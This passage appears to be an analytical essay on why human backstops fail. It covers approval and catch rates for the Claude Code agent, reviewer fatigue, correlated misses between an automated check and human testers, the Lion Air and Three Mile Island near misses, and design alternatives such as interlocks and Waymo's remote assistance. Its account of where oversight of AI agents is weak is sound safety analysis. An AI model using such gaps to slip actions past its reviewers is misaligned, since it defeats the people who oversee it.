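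Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, so they can be critical when they have a whole approach to consider.

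Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, in each session, replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. An automated check that Anthropic was introducing to replace most human approvals blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
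| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having people review whatever the check allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped in this test from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands. If the testers' 13.6% catch rate had held for these, they would have stopped about 16, but they stopped only six. In Swain and Guttmann's formula, this is a dependence of about 0.6, above the level they call high. The estimate is rough because six is a small number, but it suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise.

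As testers tired, they refused fewer of the dangerous commands, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users in general refuse 3% of all requests, so the tired testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

The testers had less at stake than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its check was better. The article doesn't say how many safe commands the check blocked in the test. Still, the 13.6% catch rate is lower than any in the medical experiments, even though the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

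Reading agents' output more carefully would take a lot of time. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each user instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. The crucial mistake may also occur long before the failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run and became apparent much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and the agents usually ignored it. There was often evidence that a human reviewer could have found, but only by reading the early steps closely.

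Better displays may not make people much better at catching failures. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's record of its steps. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

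Growth in the number of decisions can cancel an improvement in accuracy, even if reviewers stay alert. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to produce, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications than before (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

An organisation can reduce reviewers' workload by sending them only the doubtful cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much review this would take for 16 AI agents that answered questions about hospital patients' records. Without review, the agents were right in 66% to 76% of cases. Each agent rated its confidence in its answers, and the researchers assumed that a clinician would review every answer rated below a chosen level. To make the final answers reliably correct at least 76% of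 the time, 14 of the agents needed review of between 21% and 68% of cases. One more met the target only if a person reviewed everything, and another did not meet it at all. For a target of 85%, every agent needed review of more than 90% of cases.

The review workload depended on an agent's confidence as well as its accuracy. Two agents with almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, needed review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases, because the second agent's confidence dropped more reliably when it was wrong. A more accurate agent may therefore need more human review than a less accurate one whose confidence is a better guide to its errors. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right and did not test this with real reviewers. If real reviewers do worse, the agents need more review or fail to qualify.

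### What experienced users do

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong, which the approval figures don't measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people move towards this approach as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they had changed how they supervised the agent, rather than simply stopped paying attention.

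It is less clear whether users catch more mistakes. They most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. The data don't include mistakes that nobody noticed, so they can't show what share of mistakes users caught.

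Expertise seems to help once a problem is visible. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, when work ran into trouble such as a failed test, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. But an AI model rated each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent, so people who recovered well may have looked more expert as a result. A human backstop also has to find mistakes that, unlike a failed test, give no visible signal.

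### When the machine is better than its reviewer

A reviewer can catch some of a machine's mistakes and still make the results worse by overruling it when it is right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting errors from the much harder goal of "synergy", in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. It also tended to fall short on decisions, which are what reviewers make, and to do better on creative tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved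 greatly since then, so it now outperforms people on more tasks.

Arithmetic explains the pattern. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *h* again the chance that the reviewer overrules a wrong output, and *f* the chance that the reviewer overrules a right one. If overruling always corrects wrong outputs and makes right ones wrong, review reduces errors only when *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. For a reviewer who catches half the machine's mistakes, the limits are as follows.

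| Machine's error rate | Share of right outputs the reviewer can overrule before doing net harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

A reviewer who wrongly overrules 1% of correct outputs can still reduce total errors when the machine is wrong 10% of the time. If the machine improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer, equally skilled, can add more errors than they remove.

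A backstop that prevents the worst errors can still be useful even if it doesn't reduce the total number. If letting a wrong output through does 100 times as much harm as overruling a right one, every limit in the table is 100 times higher, and the same reviewer is worth having even at an error rate of 0.1%. The meta-analysis compared overall performance, so it is better evidence against human review of ordinary decisions than against a human veto over catastrophic ones.

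The face recognition experiment shows that reviewers who can veto matches may also turn away many genuine people. At the strictest settings, volunteers caught 79% of false matches but failed to accept 33% of genuine ones. If one match in 1,000 were false, reviewers with those rates would turn away about 420 genuine people for every impostor they stopped. This ratio is too high for normal use, because Edakoth and colleagues picked the genuine pairs that the software rated least alike, and showing mostly false matches may have made the volunteers more suspicious. But even reviewers who rejected 1% of genuine matches would turn away about 13 genuine people for each impostor they stopped.

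## What a near miss shows about safety

Researchers can measure how often people catch a machine's errors if the errors are frequent enough. For rare and catastrophic failures, an organisation may have only a few near misses to learn from, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Every near miss involves a failure that got through and something that stopped it from causing that harm, so people can cite the same event as proof that a system is safe or that it is dangerous. In October 2018, the Indonesian airline Lion Air had only one night to interpret a near miss before the same aircraft crashed.

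### Two flights on the same aircraft

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 flew from Denpasar, on Bali, to Jakarta with 182 passengers. Engineers had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which air meets the wing. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator.

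The false reading triggered the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, throughout the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, the reading also triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines affected how the plane handled at high angles of attack. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and neither the pilots' manuals nor their training mentioned the system.

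The captain compared the instruments, found that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. As he looked down for the checklist, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told him the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain then noticed the trim moving nose-down by itself. He treated this as a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots memorise a procedure, and used two switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he reconnected it a few minutes later, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta.

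Press accounts gave the off-duty pilot a larger role than KNKT did. The Jakarta Post's *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (2019) notes that media reports credited him with saving more than 100 lives, and the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) mentions reports that he helped disable the system. In KNKT's account, the captain diagnosed the problem, while the off-duty pilot warned about the dive, asked whether to turn back and later helped with monitoring and calculations.

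The captain chose to continue to Jakarta, partly because none of his three checklists told him to land at the nearest suitable airport. KNKT called the decision highly unusual. Boeing had records of 27 flights on 737s since 2001 in which the stick shaker activated, and only five of those crews, including this one, continued to their destination.

After landing, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the speed and altitude displays had disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway trim or the cut-out switches, which were back in their normal position. An engineer in Jakarta flushed part of the air-pressure system, tested it and released the aircraft. The MAX should also have displayed a message that its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software mistake had disabled it on aircraft without an optional gauge, including Lion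 Air's. KNKT thought the captain would most likely have logged the message if it had appeared, and that the matching maintenance task would have exposed the faulty sensor.

The captain told the airline's safety department a little more. His electronic report mentioned a trim system "running to the wrong direction", but he filed it outside office hours. The department acknowledged it at about 8.30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

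The crew on the morning of 29 October faced the same false reading. The first officer spent several minutes finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, while the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times by trimming the nose up. The captain then handed over control without explaining how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft hit the sea about a minute later, killing all 189 people aboard.

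Roger Cox, a retired American accident investigator quoted by Fortune (2018), wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not. KNKT's findings suggest several reasons. An engineer had told the first captain about the new sensor, which may have helped him suspect his instruments. The captain also noticed the trim moving and had a third pilot to watch the aircraft. The second crew had only the incomplete log, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of the log.

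Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes a KNKT investigator, Nurcahyo Utomo, as saying that the crash required all nine of the contributing factors in the report. Seven of them, including the reliance on one sensor and the calibration error, already existed when the aircraft left Denpasar. The eighth was the incomplete log from that flight, which landed safely, and the ninth was the second crew's difficulty in managing the emergency.

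### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had counted on pilots to deal with an unwanted MCAS activation. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that they would readily recognise the resulting movement, respond within three seconds and use the procedures they had memorised. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

This classification determined how reliable the sensor had to be. KNKT gives the limit as one in 100,000 for a major failure and one in ten million for a hazardous one. From the single failure in the young MAX fleet, it estimated a rate of about one per million flight hours, which meets the first limit but is ten times the second. One failure is a poor basis for a rate, but the assumption about pilots clearly mattered a lot. KNKT concluded that a more severe classification should have ruled out relying on one sensor.

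Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. The NTSB found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that these tests left out the stick shaker and several alerts that a real sensor failure also sets off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim out each one fully.

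The safe landing on 28 October was already evidence against these assumptions. The crew pulled back on the column within two or three seconds, but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations to work out what was wrong and stop it. KNKT also points out that the certification rules leave human error out of the probability calculation, even when the crew must deal with the failure. This treats the pilots' failure rate as zero.

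After the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual telling pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX had a similar sensor failure. Its crew apparently used the switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people aboard died. Only the first of the three crews survived, although the third had much better information about the fault.

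Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors and stay off if they differ too much. The new version activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training that covered MCAS.

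### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry had missed a similar warning four decades earlier. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A gauge showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. The operators concluded there was too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised the valve was open, and they closed a second valve behind it. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its core was undamaged.

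On 28 March 1979 the equivalent valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the level in the same way and also cut back the emergency cooling. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed. This reactor had been at 97% power, more than two hours passed before anyone shut the second valve, and about half the core melted.

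More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memo that the 1977 failure at Davis-Besse could well have damaged the fuel if the plant had been at full power. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had told other plants what their operators should do. The details of the Davis-Besse failure showed that trained operators would misread a stuck valve and make the problem worse, and that low power had given them time to recover. Someone who looked only at the outcome could have concluded that operators catch such failures.

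### How much survival proves

These warnings are easy to recognise now because disasters followed them. More often, the record contains only alarms that ended well. Suppose someone doesn't know whether each alarm carries a 1% or a 30% chance of catastrophe. If the alarms are independent, the chance of surviving ten of them is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, at 1% and 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, at 30%. Survival is therefore about 32 times as likely at 1%. Someone who initially thought the 30% figure ten times as likely as the 1% figure should now think the 1% figure about three times as likely as the 30% figure.

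A long run of rescues is somewhat reassuring, but a single survived alarm favours the lower figure by only 1.4 to 1. Even ten are weak evidence about small risks, favouring a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per alarm over a 1% chance by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 300 independent alarms without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance per alarm is below 1%.

Total risk also depends on how many alarms there are. Two countries might each start the decade thinking the 1% and 30% figures equally likely. If one then has a single alarm and the other has ten, all without disaster, the first should put the chance of catastrophe in its next alarm at 13%, and the second at about 2%. But if each has as many alarms in the next decade as in the last, the total risk is about 13% for the first and 12% for the second, because the second country's larger number of alarms almost cancels out its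 lower risk per alarm.

The calculation also treats all alarms as equally dangerous. If nine of ten alarms each carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the tenth carries a 30% chance, the chance of surviving all ten is still 69%. A good record can therefore include a very dangerous event. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 came at a time of great tension, and a hundred harmless alarms in quieter years would have been weak evidence about how leaders would respond to it.

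Many near misses never become public. The official count of serious American nuclear weapon accidents is 32, but the journalist Eric Schlosser thinks there have probably been hundreds, according to Dan Drollette's *Introduction* to an issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on close calls. Finding more harmless accidents would lower the estimated danger of each one but raise their estimated frequency. A drop in reports can also be misleading. Peter Madsen's research on two decades of NASA flights, described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), found that near misses were less likely to be reported when the agency put less emphasis on safety.

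### Catastrophes that leave nobody to count them

Survivorship is a more basic problem. Someone who plays Russian roulette can look back only on rounds they survived, however many chambers were loaded. Similarly, if a catastrophe would have killed everyone, anyone who examines the record will find no catastrophe, whether the risk per alarm was 1% or 30%. On this argument, surviving ten alarms is not evidence for one figure over the other.

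The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports the opposite view. Many expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He could not have lived to observe any other result, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, a world that went through ten alarms, each with a 30% chance of destroying it, would probably not have survived, so the fact that people are alive to study the record is evidence that the risk was lower.

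Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right, but the answer matters less if a catastrophe would leave many people alive. If we accept the survivorship argument and reason as if we were equally likely to be any of the people left alive across all possible histories, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people a catastrophe would spare.

| Share of people who would survive a catastrophe | How strongly ten survived alarms favour 1% over 30% |
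|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 32 to 1 |
| Half | 17 to 1 |
| One in ten | 4.4 to 1 |
| One in a hundred | 1.3 to 1 |
| Nobody | 1 to 1 |

Survivorship bias hardly affects the evidence about airliners and power stations, because an accident leaves almost everyone alive to learn about it. If a nuclear war would kill nearly everybody, the bias could make the record of past nuclear alarms far less reassuring. The details of those alarms would still be useful. People who had lived through ten alarms that each had a 30% chance of causing war should expect to find some very narrow escapes in the archives. If the chance had been 1% each time, they should mostly find incidents that ended early.

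### How close each event came

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who applies engineering risk methods to nuclear deterrence, argues for studying the details of near misses. His *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year since 1955 to tossing a coin that comes up heads if there is a nuclear war. Sixty-six tails in a row are weak evidence about the coin, since a 1% annual risk would produce such a run about half the time. An observer would learn more by noticing that the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, as it did in the Cuban missile crisis. President John F. Kennedy later put the chance of war in that crisis at between one in three and even.

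Hellman's best example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. In that crash, a tyre burst on debris, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at least ten times as often as slower airliners' tyres, and more than 10% of Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. The first two steps had therefore happened repeatedly, and engineers could have estimated the chances of the other two from fires on other aircraft.

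The same method would have worked for the 737 MAX. On 28 October a sensor failed, MCAS activated repeatedly, and the crew went more than three minutes without knowing why. The only further step needed for a crash was a crew failing to find the answer in time.

Hellman's figures for nuclear war are much less convincing. He suggests a 25% chance that the Soviet submarine B-59 would have used its nuclear torpedo in 1962, reasoning that one of two officers wanted to fire it. But firing also required a third officer's consent, and the views of two people are no basis for a percentage. He puts the risk of nuclear war at roughly 1% a year, and acknowledges that a thorough analysis needs much more research. His method is more useful for finding the weak steps in a system than for calculating the chance that all of them will fail.

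### How people respond to near misses

People have to take a near miss seriously to study how close it came to failure, but near misses often make them feel safer. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments on near misses in which chance had prevented a failure. In one, participants rated a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure, and they tended to treat the narrow escape as a success. In another, students operated a simulated Mars rover, weighing progress against the risk of damaging its wheels. Those who knew of earlier near misses felt less at risk and made riskier decisions than those who did not.

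Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable when the danger is unknown, because surviving is some evidence that the danger is low, as the calculation with ten alarms shows. But when people already know the odds, a lucky escape is no reason to change their estimate. The students in the rover experiment were in this position, because Dillon and Tinsley gave them all data on failures. Only one group also received a paragraph about near misses.

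*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) extended the research to hazards such as hurricanes. It found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of later hazards, according to an abstract quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015). People who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more willing to take precautions. This supports the earlier result, but it is not an independent replication because two of the three researchers also ran the first experiments.

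Radiation oncology staff, too, can interpret a near miss as "we avoided failure" or "we nearly failed". *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (Jung et al., 2021) found that they did not treat all near misses alike when deciding what to report. The gaps in the first Lion Air captain's log are consistent with this problem, although KNKT attributes them mainly to his incomplete understanding of the fault.

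Repeated near misses can make an organisation even less attentive. Dillon describes how similar near misses come to seem normal, and notes that in the space shuttle programme only an occasional large failure renewed interest in anomalies. Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. That is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it doesn't show what share of them lead to disaster, because investigators look for earlier warnings mainly after something has gone wrong.

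### What an organisation may infer

After a rescue, an organisation knows that the failure can happen and that its earlier safeguards did not stop it, as it would if the event had ended badly. How much credit the last safeguard deserves depends on whether it was planned. If somebody carried out a planned check, the rescue is one successful trial of that check. An operator answering an alarm is usually assumed to fail one time in ten, and it would take 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the check fails less often than that. If the rescue depended on a third person who happened to be in the cockpit, the organisation should record that its own safeguards failed.

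On the night of 28 October, a full report would have shown Lion Air that the trim had repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' inputs, and that nobody had found the cause. That was enough reason to ground the aircraft, even though the crew had landed it safely and the airline could not have calculated the next crew's chances.

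## Designing systems that do not need a rescue

Since Boeing redesigned MCAS, 737 MAX pilots no longer have to rescue the aircraft because of one faulty sensor. Designers in other industries have removed the need for a rescue in several different ways. Every method has a drawback, usually expense or false alarms, and none works everywhere.

### Fail-safe defaults

A fail-safe default protects people even if nobody notices a fault. Some of the safety valves in the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor, run on compressed air. The NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, a review of the design, notes that these valves fail safe when they lose air. However, a broken air line can then trigger a protective action when nothing is wrong with the reactor itself.

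Michigan's fraud-detection system could find claimants guilty by default if they didn't answer its questionnaire. A fail-safe version would have made no finding until somebody had reached the claimant. If all 40,195 findings the computer made alone came from unanswered questionnaires, Michigan would have given up about 6,000 correct findings and avoided about 34,200 false ones.

The method only works if the system has a safe state it can default to. A crane usually has one, because the driver can make it safe by stopping it. A reactor has one only in part, because shutting it down ends the chain reaction but the fuel keeps producing heat that has to be removed. An airliner has no safe state until it lands.

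### Independent automatic protection

An interlock is an automatic device that stops a machine or blocks an action when a measurement passes a limit. It protects best when it has its own sensor, logic, and valve or switch, so that a fault in the main system can't disable it too. In the United States, Criterion 5 of the NRC's *10 CFR 50 App A* applies the same idea to neighbouring reactors. Two reactors may share safety equipment only if sharing will not significantly impair the equipment's ability to do its job, including the orderly shutdown of one reactor while the other has an accident.

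Suppose that once every ten years a plant faces a dangerous demand, a situation that will end in an accident unless a safeguard works. If the only safeguard is an operator who fails one time in ten, the plant will have an accident every 100 years on average. If it is instead an interlock that fails one time in a hundred, the average is one every 1,000 years. If the plant has both and they fail independently, the average is one every 10,000 years.

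| Protection | Chance that all of it fails | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 years |
| Operator | 1 in 10 | 100 years |
| Interlock | 1 in 100 | 1,000 years |
| Operator and interlock, independent | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 years |
| Operator and interlock, partly sharing a sensor | 1 in 182 | About 1,800 years |
| Two interlocks, independent | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 years |
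| Two interlocks, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 1,681 | About 17,000 years |

The fifth row assumes that half of the interlock's failures come from a bad sensor that also silences the operator's alarm, so the operator adds much less than the tenfold improvement the plant paid for. The last row assumes that one in 20 failures of the first interlock also disables the second. Even this small overlap removes more than four-fifths of the benefit that full independence would bring.

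Analysts can easily count the same person twice in a safety calculation, once as the cause of a problem and again as the safeguard against it. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar, 2026) requires the operator who answers an alarm to be a different person from the one who caused the problem. In one of its examples, an operator closes the wrong valve once in ten years, and the plant will tolerate one accident in 1,000 years. Rajeshkumar credits the alarm response with stopping nine cases in ten, so the automatic trip can be allowed to fail one time in ten. But the person answering the alarm appears to be the operator who closed the valve. Without that credit, the trip must fail no more than one time in a hundred, which requires much better equipment.

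An interlock costs money, needs testing and maintenance, and can interfere with the system it protects. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking in its Tempe test car partly to avoid such interference.

### Sensors that use different physics

Two sensors of the same type can make the same mistake for the same reason. The redesigned 737 MAX compares two vanes of the same kind, so ice could in principle mislead both. The satellite that Soviet engineers added in 1984 gave a second angle of view, which was enough to deal with reflected sunlight. Radar goes further because it detects missiles by radio echo, which sunlight on clouds does not affect.

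Designers also have to decide what the system should do when its sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real dangers and gives a false alarm on 1% of safe occasions, independently of the others.

| Rule for acting | Misses a real danger | Acts on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

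With two sensors, the designer can only trade one kind of error for the other. A third sensor reduces both, but it costs more and gives the full benefit only if the three are independent. Independence is usually easier to argue for sensors that work on different principles.

Another drawback is delay, as the Soviet warning system shows. Leaders who waited for the radars to confirm a satellite alarm would have been much safer from a false alarm, but would have lost about half their warning time in a real attack.

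### Time in which nobody has to act

Nuclear regulators expect automatic systems to protect a plant while its operators work out what has happened. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that no human intervention should be necessary for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. Automatic systems should handle any fault that needs a faster response. A designer therefore can't make up for a small water tank by assuming that somebody will open a valve in the tenth minute. ONR cites similar rules from European regulators and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose guidance suggests allowing at least 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

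ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle, based on the premise that people are most likely to err just after a fault, when they are under stress, alarms are going off and they don't yet understand the situation. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators take.

Under ONR's version of the rule, the analyst counts time from when the operators are alerted that the plant needs protection. Suppose they need 12 minutes to understand the fault and choose a response, and five minutes to carry it out. The analyst still assumes that they start the response at minute 30 and finish at minute 35. If the plant is safe as long as they finish by minute 45, there are ten minutes to spare. If they have to finish by minute 25, the designer needs an automatic system. If they need 40 minutes rather than 12 before they can act, the analyst has to assume that they start at minute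 40.

The rule is deliberately pessimistic. The operators at Davis-Besse found their stuck valve after about 20 minutes, and an analyst following the rule would have given them no credit for it. The rule still allows operators to start a safety system early or repair one that has failed. The design should only prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly. Such a design would have made it much harder for the operators at Three Mile Island to cut back the emergency cooling.

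The 30-minute rule covers faults that designers have planned for. Analysts who estimate a plant's overall risk use realistic times instead. ONR allows older plants to depart from the rule if their licensees can show that automatic protection isn't reasonably practicable.

The AP1000 extends the period to 72 hours. According to design text quoted in an NRC document, its passive core cooling system can keep the reactor safely shut down for that long without operator action. The system has no pumps and needs no power from outside the plant or from the plant's ordinary generators. It uses gravity, differences in density and stored energy. A description of the reactor hosted by APCNEAN, an Argentine association of nuclear professionals, gives the approach as "to eliminate operator action rather than automate it".

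The natural forces that drive the passive system are weak. The NRC noted in its review of the design that a one-way valve could stick when there is little pressure to push it open. Westinghouse changed some of the valves so that they normally rest open, and tests reduced but did not eliminate the uncertainty about how the cooling would behave. The NRC therefore also oversees important pumps and generators that can back up the passive system. After 72 hours the plant may need such equipment to refill the passive system or take over the cooling. People still have to bring in water and fuel during a long emergency, but they have three days to do that, rather than a few minutes to interpret a gauge.

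### Delays, limits and reversible actions

Extra room can help in the same way as extra time. In *Understanding Human "Error"*, Marc Green compares a driver in a seven-foot lane with one in a twelve-foot lane. A car is about six feet wide, so a driver who drifts a foot to one side enters the next lane on the narrow road but makes no error on the wide one. Wider lanes usually cost more, and Green thinks designers often save the money by assuming people will perform better than they do.

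A delay gives people or other safeguards time to stop a harmful action before it takes effect. According to Podvig, the Soviet launch procedure in 1983 included a long delay, which meant that the first warheads of a real attack might have landed before the Soviet Union launched its own. A delay generally makes a system safer only if it holds back a dangerous action. Uber's software instead held back emergency braking.

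Limits confine a system to places or amounts where its mistakes do less harm. A bank might let an AI agent pay bills of up to £100 and hold anything larger overnight. The agent could still make many small wrong payments, so the bank would also need a daily limit. A customer with an urgent large bill would have to wait.

Reversible actions let people correct mistakes. An AI agent can safely make almost any change to a copy of a database, because the owner can throw the copy away. But somebody still has to discover the mistake before the copy replaces the original. Michigan could repay money it had wrongly taken, but it could not undo the harm to people who went without wages in the meantime.

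### Driving without a rescuer in the seat

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines several of these methods and carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Its service is the largest test so far of whether a machine can operate without a person ready to take the wheel.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. That is 82% below its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. Front-to-rear crashes were only 48% less frequent and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, although the figures don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

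The company calculated these figures itself, but an independent study supports them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes. The institute relied on mileage that Waymo volunteered, and its president warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. In Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its past record is an uncertain guide to how safe the current cars are.

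Both studies compare Waymo with ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk or drowsy. Neither compares it with the same software under human supervision, which would directly test whether a supervisor helps. But Waymo's record suggests that the supervisor's job would be hard. Its cars have about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, so a supervisor riding 30,000 miles a year would see one about every 50 years. Smaller problems would come up more often, but few people could stay alert for such a rare event.

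### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo still uses remote workers, and a car can send them a question when its software can't determine with confidence what to do. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program self-driving cars to stop and request help in such situations.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

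SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. The number of separate cars may be lower, because Waymo's data cover nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, and one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

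A small rise in demand can cause a long queue. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 questions a minute and normally receive 15. If a power cut doubles the number to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car. The real delays may also have caused further delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suspects that companies lack good ways of deciding which requests to answer first.

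The entire fleet relied on the same remote workers, and one event made all the cars need them at once. The same problem arises when a machine and its reviewer are not independent. A company that plans for the average number of requests in effect assumes that its cars get confused independently. When the remote workers fell behind, police officers and firefighters had to rescue the cars, although they did not work for Waymo and the city objected to this.

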